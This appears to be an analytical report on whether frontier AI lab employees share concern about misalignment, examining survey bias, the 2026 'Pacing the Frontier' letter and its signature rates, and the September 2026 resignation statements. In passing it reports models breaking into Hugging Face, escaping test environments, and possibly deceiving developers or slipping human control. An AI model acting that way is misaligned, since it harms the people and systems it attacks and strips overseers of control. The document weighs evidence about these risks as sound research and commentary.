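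It is hard to know how much being worried about misalignment changes a person's chance of replying to a survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues' paper on the AI Impacts survey, reports that most groups responded at similar rates. One of the larger differences was that women took part at about 66% of the overall rate, which suggests using a ratio of around 1.5 between the response rates of worried and unworried people. If 40% of respondents were worried, the true share would be 31% if worried people were 1.5 times as likely to reply, or 50% if unworried people were. For the true share to be 20%, worried people would have to be 2.7 times as likely to reply.

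A difference of that size is plausible, because LEAP's first survey came close to it. People with ties to effective altruism were about 2.4 times as likely as other invitees to respond. Interest in AI risk probably affects who joins LEAP more than who answers the AI Impacts survey, because LEAP takes far more time and its subject is obvious from the invitation. A survey of company employees would probably have the same problem if they were told it was about extinction. Open letters are an even worse measure of opinion, because people who disagree have no way to say so.

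A separate problem is that lab employees are less likely than academics to participate. They may be busier or more worried about breaking confidentiality agreements, and neither would show whether they fear misalignment. The surveys therefore underrepresent the people whose shared concern is in question, and adding thousands more university researchers would not help.

A better approach would be to survey fewer people and get a larger share of them to answer. One commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* suggested that AI Impacts could have chosen about 4,000 researchers at random and paid them $100 each. A frontier developer could do this more easily, because it already has a complete list of its staff and can give them time to answer. If 80% of staff replied and 60% of those agreed that misalignment was a serious catastrophic risk, then between 48% and 68% of all staff would agree, whatever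 the non-respondents thought. That assumes employees answered honestly, which would depend on whether they trusted the company not to trace their answers.

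## Open letters signed by staff

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a public letter about preparing to slow AI development. The signatories included roughly 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. No published survey has reached nearly as many people at frontier developers. But the letter does not contain the words "extinction" or "misalignment", and its signatories hold very different views about both.

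### Two earlier letters

The *Statement on AI Risk*, which the American non-profit Center for AI Safety published in May 2023, is a single sentence calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed it as heads of their companies, but their signatures are little evidence of what their employees believe. The statement also doesn't specify how AI would cause extinction, so someone who mainly feared engineered pandemics could have signed it.

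In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that losing control of autonomous AI systems could end in human extinction, and they wanted the freedom to talk about this risk. AI for Less Suffering, a website that catalogues claims about AI, lists their four demands. They asked companies not to use non-disparagement agreements to silence criticism about risk, and to give staff a verifiably anonymous way to report concerns. They also asked companies to support a culture in which staff can criticise them to regulators and the public, and not to retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

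Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, all of them current or former OpenAI staff. Their caution is easy to understand, because OpenAI had only just dropped exit agreements under which former employees who criticised the company could lose their equity. Thirteen people are far too few to represent several thousand, but the letter showed that some employees who were worried about extinction were also nervous about saying so. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose estimate of departures from OpenAI appeared two months later, signed by name. The names of at least three other signatories, Neel Nanda, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, also appear on the 2026 letter.

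### The text of "Pacing the Frontier"

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The letter consists of two short paragraphs and a request.

The letter's first sentence is that AI could help create a dramatically better future, though this is not guaranteed. Almost anyone could agree with that. The second is that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. A signatory could accept this as a description of what the companies believe while thinking they are wrong.

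The letter's third sentence says that it's hard to predict how much automation will speed up progress, but that there is "a real risk" that capabilities accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". This is the closest the letter comes to expressing a shared concern about misalignment. It describes something like loss of control, but gives no probability and doesn't say what the uncontrolled systems would do, so one signatory might be picturing human extinction and another a worse version of the Hugging Face attack.

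The signatories write in the second paragraph that society "may need the option to buy time". This is cautious in two ways, since they say only that society may need the option, and an option can go unused. The time would be used to "address emerging risks", improve security and supervise AI more closely. The signatories add that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole.

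Finally, they ask the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They don't specify the tools, but Dean and Larsen's proposal for auditing how companies divide their computing power is one possible example. They also mention existing work on monitoring model releases. Mowshowitz interprets this as a way to sell the idea to the White House as an extension of current policy.

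The signatories were asking for the ability to slow down later, not for any company to slow down in July 2026. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause". Some of the coverage blurred this distinction, including ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN wire story that opens by reporting that staff had urged the government to slow AI development. Asking for an immediate slowdown would imply that the danger is already serious enough to justify giving something up, whereas asking for the ability to slow down later implies only that it might become so.

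### Who signed, and how the organisers found them

Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The letter circulated privately before publication, and The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatories on the first day. The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August, when the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote *Open letters about AI development*.

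About 86% of the people on the list on 2 August had signed by the end of the first day, most of them presumably while the letter was still private. Whether someone signed must have depended heavily on whether a colleague sent it to them. Mowshowitz also thinks that the organisers concentrated on senior people, since far more than 4% of the best-known people signed.

The most useful record of the signatures is a plain-text copy of the list and its comments, which the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier* on the day of publication. It contains 867 names and 267 anonymous entries, each with an employer and many with a job title. Readers can check a named entry against the person's public profile or papers, but they have to trust the organisers about the anonymous ones. The organisers knew the identity of at least one person they listed under another name. An OpenAI employee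 known online as Roon reports signing under a real name, which the organisers changed to "roon" because they thought it was "cooler".

Someone who reads only the top of the list could also get the wrong impression of where the signatories worked. Employees of Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic are mixed fairly evenly among the first few hundred names, but long stretches further down contain almost nobody from outside Anthropic and OpenAI. Overall, 47% of the 1,134 signatories worked at Anthropic, 29% at OpenAI, 17% at Google and 5% at Meta.

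Amodei signed for Anthropic with four co-founders, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Benjamin Mann and Chris Olah. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also signed, as did Mark Chen, its chief research officer, and Saachi Jain, who runs its safety teams. Google DeepMind's signatories included Jasjeet Sekhon, its chief strategy officer, and Anca Dragan and Rohin Shah from its safety leadership. Shengjia Zhao, Dawn Song and Summer Yue signed from Meta. Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, added his name later. He and Jan Leike, who also signed, had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team.

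These names fit Samuel Marks's claim that senior employees are the most concerned, but they don't confirm it, because organisers who wanted press coverage would have looked for famous signatories whatever junior staff thought.

The list is more informative about people outside the safety teams. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic and so is as responsible as almost anyone for making Claude more capable, commented that rapid acceleration "might be dangerous for society" and that the ability to slow down is therefore prudent. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, went further, writing of being "quite afraid" of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Recruiters and account executives signed too. Some people who did not take their jobs to work on safety are plainly concerned, though the list can't show how common this is.

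Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Anthropic pointed to research it had published in June, in which it argued for tools to pace development. OpenAI said that the world might at some point need to slow frontier development, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Meta declined to comment to CNN, and Google did not immediately respond. The Next Web reported that on the day Meta's chief scientist signed, the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that talk at rival labs was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

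Signing is easier with an employer's endorsement. An Anthropic employee who signed was publicly agreeing with the chief executive and the company's published position, which is comfortable even for someone who hasn't thought hard about the question. A Google employee had no such endorsement, so a Google signature may be better evidence of what the signatory personally thinks than an Anthropic one.

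### Signature rates

Andrew Trask, who runs the privacy non-profit OpenMined, divided the number of signatures from each company by its number of employees on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduces the figures, which date from the evening of 28 July. The table adds two columns. One shows what the rate would be if half of each company's staff were technical and only technical staff had signed. The other shows the proportion of signatures that were anonymous, based on akrolsmir's copy.

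| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Rate | Rate if half of staff are technical | Anonymous signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 19.6% | 24% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 6.7% | 18% |
| Google / DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 3.9% | 35% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% | 8.3% | 24% |

Trask counted signatures by searching the web page for each company's name, which could also pick up mentions in job titles and comments. Akrolsmir's figures for the same day are slightly lower, at 533, 330 and 191. New signatures may explain some of the difference, which hardly changes the rates: the lower figures give 9.6%, 3.2% and 1.9%. If signatures over the next few days were divided among the companies in the same way, Anthropic's rate had reached about 11% by 2 August.

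If people sign only what they believe, these rates are minimum levels of agreement. At least 9.8% of Anthropic's staff accept the letter's text, and the true figure could be anything above that. Those who didn't sign include people who think the letter is wrong, people who agree with it but dislike petitions, and people who were away at the end of July.

A low signing rate could understate how many staff are concerned about losing control of AI. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, over 90%, signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board reinstated Altman. They signed within days, while the company was in turmoil and their jobs and the value of their shares were at stake. "Pacing the Frontier" came with no comparable urgency or personal stakes, and 3.3% of OpenAI's staff signed it. Because the circumstances were so different, the gap between the two rates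 doesn't show how much staff care about losing control of AI relative to Altman's job.

Counting only technical staff would raise all the rates, because many employees work in sales, recruiting or accounting. Job titles on the list suggest that most signatories are technical, although many give no title. If all of them are, the rate among technical staff is the overall rate divided by the technical share of the company's employees. If that share is one half at Anthropic, almost a fifth of its technical staff signed.

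The technical share of staff, *t*, probably differs between companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have their own sales forces, whereas Google DeepMind can leave most of the selling to the rest of Google. If 80% of DeepMind's staff are technical, its rate rises only to 2.4%, and Anthropic's rate is eight times as high instead of five. None of the three has published a count of technical staff that would give *t*.

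Google's figure is also uncertain because Trask's total of 10,219 seems to cover only DeepMind, while most of the signatories are listed simply under "Google". One is a security officer for media and entertainment clients at Google Cloud, and dozens are software engineers who name no team. If a third of the 199 signatories work outside DeepMind, DeepMind's rate is 1.3%. Dividing by Google's entire staff of well over 100,000 would give a rate nearer 0.1%, but would also count a huge number of people who have nothing to do with frontier models. LinkedIn's total may also include people who have left DeepMind, which would make the calculated rate too low.

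The same difficulty is worse for Meta. Its 62 signatories include the chief scientist, but also a content producer, a network engineer and someone who writes software for its virtual reality division. The share of Meta's whole workforce that signed is tiny and means very little.

### Why the rate at Anthropic is five times Google's

Anthropic's staff may be more worried. Several of its founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and the company has since attracted people who share that concern. Jacob Coxon's comparison of Anthropic with OpenAI supports this explanation. But the gap probably doesn't come from the alignment teams. Shah, Nanda, Sebastian Farquhar and many of their colleagues at DeepMind signed, including people who list their work as "Deep Alignment" and "Amplified Oversight". If most of DeepMind's alignment staff signed, the difference comes from the thousands of other employees,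 whom outsiders know least about.

Differences in how the letter spread could produce a gap this large even if staff at both companies held the same beliefs. Suppose that at every company, 30% of the people who receive the letter from a colleague sign it. If it reaches a third of Anthropic's staff and a fifteenth of Google DeepMind's, 10% of staff will sign at Anthropic and 2% at DeepMind. A letter that five Anthropic co-founders support could reach most of the company in an afternoon. At DeepMind, which is larger and belongs to a very large parent company, it may have circulated only among friends of the first recipients. The organisers could easily test this explanation by publishing when each person signed and how they heard of the letter.

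Company culture is harder to separate from belief. Anthropic's leaders talk about catastrophe in public, and its staff can do so without seeming odd or disloyal. Someone at Google with the same fears might see a petition as unprofessional. But people choose employers partly for their culture, and working among worried colleagues can change a person's mind, so it may not be possible to say exactly how much of the gap comes from culture and how much from belief.

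The 267 anonymous signatures are the best evidence about fear of consequences. On akrolsmir's list, 35% of Google's signatories are anonymous (67 of 191), compared with 24% at Anthropic (128 of 533) and 18% at OpenAI (58 of 330). This is consistent with signing having felt riskier at Google, which had not endorsed the letter. Google has also lost two major antitrust cases in the United States, so its employees have more reason than most to be careful about a document on coordinating with competitors. Two signatories, Geoff Penington of OpenAI and Stephanie Chan of Google, mention antitrust law as an obstacle to coordination. In September, chatbot subscribers sued several AI companies over their leaders' support for slowing down.

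Still, fear alone is unlikely to account for the gap. To match Anthropic's rate, Google would have needed about 1,000 signatures, roughly 800 more than it had. If 800 more employees agreed with the letter but were too afraid to sign even anonymously, they would have outnumbered Google's anonymous signatories twelve to one. That could happen if employees didn't trust the organisers to protect their names, but it would take a lot of fear at a company whose head of AI safety had signed openly.

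Fear of their employer can't be the only reason people signed anonymously. Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's signatories withheld their names even though their chief executive had signed. Some may have wanted to avoid abuse online, or worried about a future employer or a visa. At Meta only 11 of 62 were anonymous, despite Zuckerberg's hostility to this kind of talk. That figure is unreliable because so few people signed, and it may understate the fear there, since the most nervous employees may not have signed at all.

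Recruitment and culture probably explain much of the gap, and differences in belief may well explain some of it too. The fivefold difference therefore doesn't measure how much more worried Anthropic's staff are.

xAI is a more extreme case. All but 18 of the 1,134 signatories worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta, and most of the remaining 18 were at companies such as Thinking Machines, Inherent, Microsoft and Amazon. So even if a few of xAI's staff signed, almost all of them did not. Their owner is not simply opposed to oversight, because Elon Musk had endorsed Hassabis's proposal for an international standards body, ABC7 reports. Staff could also have signed anonymously, as single employees of the smaller companies Mistral and Imbue did. The likeliest explanation may be a dull one, that the organisers had few contacts at xAI. If so, its absence from the list says almost nothing about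 what its employees believe.

### Whether the signatories agree with one another

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, said of the letter, "I'm glad this is consensus across labs." He was talking about the value of having an option to change the pace, and "consensus" fairly describes the signers' views on that point. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the "strong consensus" was striking among such bitter rivals. Neither remark shows a consensus among all the companies' employees, about 96% of whom had not signed.

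Others read much more into it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a "chilling consensus" that progress may soon demand a slowdown. Mowshowitz concludes that many employees expect AI research to accelerate soon and "are terrified of what might happen next". The claim that they expect acceleration is well supported, but "terrified" describes only some of the signatories.

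Mowshowitz also acknowledges that the letter attracted so many people because its organisers asked for preparation instead of action, chose "pace" over "pause", and avoided spelling out the existential threat. People could therefore sign without endorsing any particular view of the danger. Mowshowitz thinks this was the right tradeoff, because a blunter letter would have had fewer signatures and less influence in Washington. But the same wording makes the letter a poor guide to what its signatories believe.

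Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to this vagueness. In Soares's view, an ordinary reader will take "address emerging risks" to mean models that sometimes escape a test environment, while a signatory may mean AI systems that build their own factories and crush humanity. Soares made a similar complaint about the opening sentence, comparing it to engineers advertising better commutes on a bridge that some of them expect to collapse. Soares still called the letter progress and praised its directness about automated research.

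Soares would have preferred the signatories to say that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz agrees with that sentence but thinks many people would not have signed if the letter had used the word "stop". This is a well-informed guess. If he is right, those people either don't hold the stronger view or won't state it in public, so their signatures shouldn't count as evidence that staff share it.

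The signatories' comments support Soares's point. Akrolsmir's copy includes 70 comments, which the signatories wrote in a personal capacity. Leo Gao of OpenAI describes a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", and Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, who manages operations staff at Anthropic, calls building smarter-than-human AI without knowing how to control it "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Jeremy Hadfield, also of Anthropic, does not think the current pace is dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer of Meta expects a good outcome but takes the risk of a catastrophic one seriously. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thinks a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one.

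Some of the disagreement among signatories is about what to worry about. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic lists labour markets, democratic institutions and the environment alongside safety. Toby Scales of Google Cloud objects to capital markets shaping the technology. Alex Zhao of OpenAI is most concerned about an arms race with China, which could push people into reckless deployments. Dylan Moore, also of OpenAI, wants the United States to keep its lead. All four signed the same text as Evan Hubinger, Marks and Coxon, who made much blunter statements less than two months later, in September.

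Misalignment comes up less often than one would expect if staff shared a concern about it. Among the first 64 comments on the list, about eight clearly mention alignment or the danger of people losing control of AI systems, or perhaps a dozen on a generous reading. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote one of these. Carroll fears that efforts to reduce misuse and misalignment will fail to keep up, and would consider even an indefinite ban on AI development. Several of the others who mention these dangers also work on safety.

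As with the open question in the UCL survey, people who don't mention a subject may still be concerned about it. Most of the comments run to a few sentences and explain why the writer signed a letter about pace, so remarks about speed and competition are to be expected. About 94% of signatories left no comment, and those who did may not be typical of the rest. Still, a small number of named people at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta say in their own words that they are worried about AI systems that people can't control.

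## What current and departing staff say

In September 2026 several Anthropic researchers said publicly that they and their colleagues believe AI could kill everyone. OpenAI's chief scientist and chief executive also sounded worried that month, but neither quantified the danger. Public statements from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI come mostly from their most senior people, who disagree with one another. Some of the best-known departures since 2024 had little or nothing to do with misalignment.

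### The exchange of September 2026

Jacob Coxon joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in 2026, partly because of its reputation for taking safety more seriously, according to Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives*. He resigned on 8 September, aged 27, and explained why in seven posts on X. The first had 169 million views within five days (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). Jan Leike's resignation post in 2024 had about 6 million.

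Coxon began by accusing both companies of acting irresponsibly, and predicted superhuman systems that could hack anything and acquire real power. In the third post he described his colleagues' views, writing that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but "express fear privately". He then argued that no private company should start the "endgame" on its own authority, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models. Finally, he asked other researchers whether they should stay quiet or call for different conditions.

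Coxon said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead.

Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied the next day: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and were not clearly on track to get one. Hubinger can speak for his own estimate, and few people are better placed to know whether Anthropic has a plan. He is a less reliable source on what others believe, and it isn't clear whether his first "we" meant his team, the company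 or the industry.

Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct, but Coxon's time frame ends in about four years and Hubinger's in ten. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over the decade, about four percentage points would fall before the end of 2030. Hubinger may think the danger comes early, in which case they agree more closely than this calculation suggests.

Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team and was posting in a personal capacity, made the broadest claim, attributing the belief to "AI developers" in general and saying that concern rises with seniority. According to The Washington Times (2026), he also wrote that many staff "desperately want to slow down" to work out how to build AI more safely. Nolan reports that Marks said they carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment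 break the internet* that Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

On 13 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". But in an essay published the day before, Amodei had called for a slower pace and ruled out halting model training, whereas Coxon was willing to consider a ban. Amodei's remark was too general to confirm Coxon's claim about what staff across the industry believe.

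### Whether OpenAI's staff are less concerned

Coxon's thread is hard to cite as proof of a shared view. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone, but also that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Both can be true if those employees accept that catastrophe is possible but give it little weight.

Coxon expanded on the difference in a TIME interview, which The Bhutanese reprinted as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*. He said OpenAI has many more people who are there "just for money" or haven't really thought about the stakes. He also said that Anthropic's staff debated the risks openly, while OpenAI's were more guarded, partly because the company leaked more. This made it hard to talk candidly or to tell what executives really thought. He spent years at OpenAI but only months at Anthropic, and some of the OpenAI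 colleagues who seemed not to have absorbed the stakes may have kept quiet about them.

Leike had made a similar complaint two years earlier. In his May 2024 resignation thread, he urged OpenAI's employees to "learn to feel the AGI" and to act with appropriate gravitas (quoted in Fortune, 2024), which suggests he didn't think they were already frightened. Leike worked on alignment and Coxon on pretraining, so their agreement is some evidence that the complaint about OpenAI's culture is accurate.

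Both also went to work at Anthropic, and moves like theirs could produce the difference that Coxon noticed. Two companies might each have 1,000 staff, 300 of whom are worried about misalignment. If 100 worried people move from one company to the other, the worried share falls to 22% at the company they left and rises to 36% at the one they joined. Nobody has changed their mind, and the industry has as many worried people as before.

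Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in a blog post that "no one is prepared" for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. According to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, he also wrote that AI systems in the next few years would probably increasingly drive their own development, and called for extreme caution. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said that navigating the risks "could go very wrong".

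The Washington Times dates Pachocki's blog post to the week before Coxon resigned, so Pachocki was not replying to him, though some coverage counts him among the people who confirmed Coxon's account. The post is better independent evidence because Pachocki wrote it before there was a viral thread to influence him, though this also makes it a weaker endorsement of Coxon's account.

Julie Steele, who works on OpenAI's safety team, did respond to the exchange, writing in a personal capacity that she also thought the industry needed to slow down. According to paddo, a second member of OpenAI's safety staff did the same. As with the July letter, people can support a slowdown without fearing misalignment. Paul Christiano went much further, writing that a rapid acceleration in capabilities could lead to an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He had once led alignment research at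 OpenAI but was only just returning as a board member, so his warning is weak evidence of what its current staff believe.

None of this contradicts Coxon's description of OpenAI, because the speakers are two executives and two members of the safety staff, who are probably more worried than most of their colleagues. The only large group of ordinary OpenAI employees to have described its own views is the few hundred who signed the July letter.

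### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The Next Web and Lichtenberg name current staff who back Coxon, but none of them worked at these three companies. We have to infer the views of employees there from older statements and from what their leaders say.

Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in July 2025 that the risk was "definitely non-zero" and probably non-negligible, but declined to give a number. Rohin Shah's alignment team there is clearly concerned too, as it describes its work as addressing existential risk. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president in Google's research division, co-wrote an article for The Economist in July 2023 arguing that fears about existential risk were overdone. Geoffrey Hinton had left Google two months earlier to speak freely about the dangers, and his views are no longer evidence of what its current staff think.

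Yann LeCun, the best-known dissenter, was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. He told the Wall Street Journal in October 2024 that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." He has long argued that language models lack abilities that even a cat has, such as understanding the physical world and planning in it. Mark Zuckerberg's complaint about talk of doom at rival labs suggests that he is not especially worried either. But Shengjia Zhao, Meta's current chief scientist, signed the July letter, so the company's senior people do not all agree.

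xAI's owner, Elon Musk, has warned about AI for over a decade. When Amodei published his essay on pacing, Musk replied "Dario is right", according to Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, left in August 2025 to start an investment firm that would support AI safety research, among other things. Jimmy Ba, another co-founder, left in February 2026 and predicted that the year would be the "most consequential" for the future of the species. Tech Brew (2026) describes Ba's farewell as amicable, and an optimist could have written the same sentence.

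Marks's claim about seniority looks plausible for Anthropic, whose founders started it partly out of concern about safety. The claim fits OpenAI reasonably well but is hard to reconcile with the views of LeCun and Zuckerberg. Marks may have been generalising from the company he knows best.

### Executives' risk estimates

The table gives public estimates by the people who lead or co-founded these companies.

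| Speaker | When and where | Estimate | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | June 2011, answers to questions on the forum LessWrong | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | October 2023, Logan Bartlett's podcast | 10–25% | Something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation |
| Elon Musk, xAI | March 2024, Abundance Summit | 10–20% | AI ending humanity |
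| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | July 2025, Lex Fridman's podcast | No figure; "definitely non-zero" | "Doom", without a precise definition |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025, to Axios | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | September 2026, quoted by The Washington Times | No figure; "could go very wrong" | Navigating AI's risks and downsides |

Only Legg and Musk were talking specifically about the end of humanity, and none of the estimates isolates misalignment. The Washington Times describes Amodei's 25% as covering loss of control, severe job disruption and dangerous misuse. If most of that probability came from misuse and job disruption, his estimate for extinction through misalignment could be well below Hubinger's. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Amodei warned of a "real danger" of civilisation-level damage,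 which is also broader than extinction.

Amodei's 2025 figure is at the top of the range he gave two years earlier. He may have become somewhat more worried, or just preferred to give a single number. Either way, he was giving similar probabilities long before Anthropic prepared to go public.

### Why people left

Lichtenberg counts at least four times since 2023 that frontier lab staff resigned or issued joint statements over safety before Coxon did. But their complaints about "safety" were very different, and several would have made sense even if misalignment were not a risk.

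Leike's complaint in 2024 was close to Coxon's. He wrote that building machines smarter than people is inherently dangerous, and that at OpenAI safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also complained about priorities and resources, having struggled to get enough computing power for his team. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI a month earlier, told Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership" and its ability to handle AGI responsibly. He was judging the company's leaders as well as the technology, so someone equally worried about the danger but with more faith in Altman might have stayed.

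Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in the same week as Leike and said he was confident that the company would build AGI that was both safe and beneficial. His statement is weak evidence against shared concern, because OpenAI's exit agreement still restricted criticism of the company when he left, according to the journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that the world was in peril. The letter, as Gizmodo quotes it, described a peril "not just" from AI or bioweapons but from a "whole series of interconnected crises". Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* adds that Sharma had found it hard to ensure that values governed actions. Neither point is a claim about misaligned models, although press reports often group Sharma with Leike and Coxon. Nothing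 in the letter shows how likely Sharma's colleagues thought extinction was.

Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in the same week over advertising. She argued in The New York Times that people had given ChatGPT an unprecedented "archive of human candor", including their medical fears and relationship troubles, and that a business selling advertisements against it could learn to manipulate them. OpenAI had promised to label advertisements and keep them from influencing answers, but Hitzig expected commercial incentives to weaken those promises, as she thought had happened at Facebook. She was describing a danger from a company pursuing profit with a model that did what the company wanted.

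OpenAI also dismissed a senior safety executive, Ryan Beiermeister, who had opposed an "adult mode" allowing pornographic content on ChatGPT. The company cited discrimination against a male employee, an accusation Beiermeister called "absolutely false", according to CNN (2026). Whichever account is right, the dispute was about a consumer product. In the same week, an OpenAI engineer wrote of finally feeling "the existential threat that AI is posing". KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* notes that the post alluded to widespread job losses, so the word "existential" alone doesn't make it an expression of concern about misalignment.

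Among former OpenAI employees, Leike, Kokotajlo and Coxon made the statements most directly relevant to whether alignment staff share a concern about misalignment. Only Coxon set out to describe what colleagues across two companies believe, and he alone had spent those years building more capable models.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

Sceptics have long suspected that AI companies talk about the end of the world to make their products sound powerful. In *Gambling with our lives*, Huamani (2026) reports both this charge and Coxon's denial that his post was a marketing stunt. The timing in September gave the charge new force because Anthropic was expected to list its shares as early as October at a valuation approaching $2 trillion, and OpenAI was preparing a listing at more than $1 trillion. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall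 (2026) remarks that the public was once again hearing that the problem was especially urgent, just as the companies were about to sell shares.

Coxon replied that he had given up his shares. Anthropic employees must stay six months before any shares vest, and he told Axios that he left after four. If he had stayed and kept quiet for two more months, he would have earned shares in one of the most valuable companies in the world. Fortune (2026) counts this in his favour, and it is good evidence that he means what he says.

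The answer has gaps, though. Coxon still holds shares in OpenAI, so he could gain if fear raises the value of AI companies generally, although accusing OpenAI's staff of not grasping the stakes would be an odd way to promote the company. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* reports that he is considering a career in independent commentary or at an auditing agency, and his new fame will help with either. Above all, his sacrifice shows only his own sincerity. Hubinger, Marks and Benton stayed at Anthropic, and what Coxon gave up doesn't affect any shares they own or expect to receive.

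There are better reasons to doubt that these three were advertising. Hubinger told prospective investors that his employer had no plan for controlling the product it hopes to build, which would be an odd way to attract them. David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, responded to the exchange by demanding a pause in Anthropic's listing until someone had investigated the claims. Anthropic's official statements were much blander, and a spokesperson pointed to "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". Hubinger was also writing about how trained systems might deceive their developers in 2019, before Anthropic existed.

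A more careful version of the charge allows that staff may be sincere. Companies decide whom to hire and promote, and what staff can say in public without getting into trouble. If talk of catastrophe helps Anthropic's image as the responsible developer, its managers have a reason to tolerate it, and sincere pessimists will become unusually visible. Managers at another company might quietly discourage the same remarks. This would exaggerate the difference in concern between Anthropic's staff and other companies' staff, but it would give no reason to doubt that Hubinger believes what he says.

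Coxon described the opposite distortion, in which executives understate their fears in public. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* offers some support for his account. Axios reporters had been talking to dozens of people inside the companies for months and found them "increasingly spooked and concerned". People speaking privately to a reporter are less likely to be promoting a share sale, though those who agree to talk may be more worried than those who don't. Axios doesn't break down its sources by company or job, and it warns that the danger itself is impossible to validate.

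Some critics focused on how the resignation reached the public. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his thread, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, sees a coordinated effort to publicise the resignation. Coxon clearly arranged some publicity in advance, as people who want attention for a warning usually do. This may explain part of the thread's reach, but it doesn't affect whether he described his colleagues accurately.

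### How well one employee can know colleagues' views

*The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces a post in which the political scientist Ian Bremmer told Coxon he was surprised anyone could reach "such a definitive conclusion after six weeks on the job". Coxon says he was at Anthropic for four months, while paddo cites a report that he joined in July, which would make it about two months. Whichever figure is right, he had met only a small part of a company with more than 5,000 employees. Bremmer's objection applies much less to OpenAI, where Coxon had worked since 2023.

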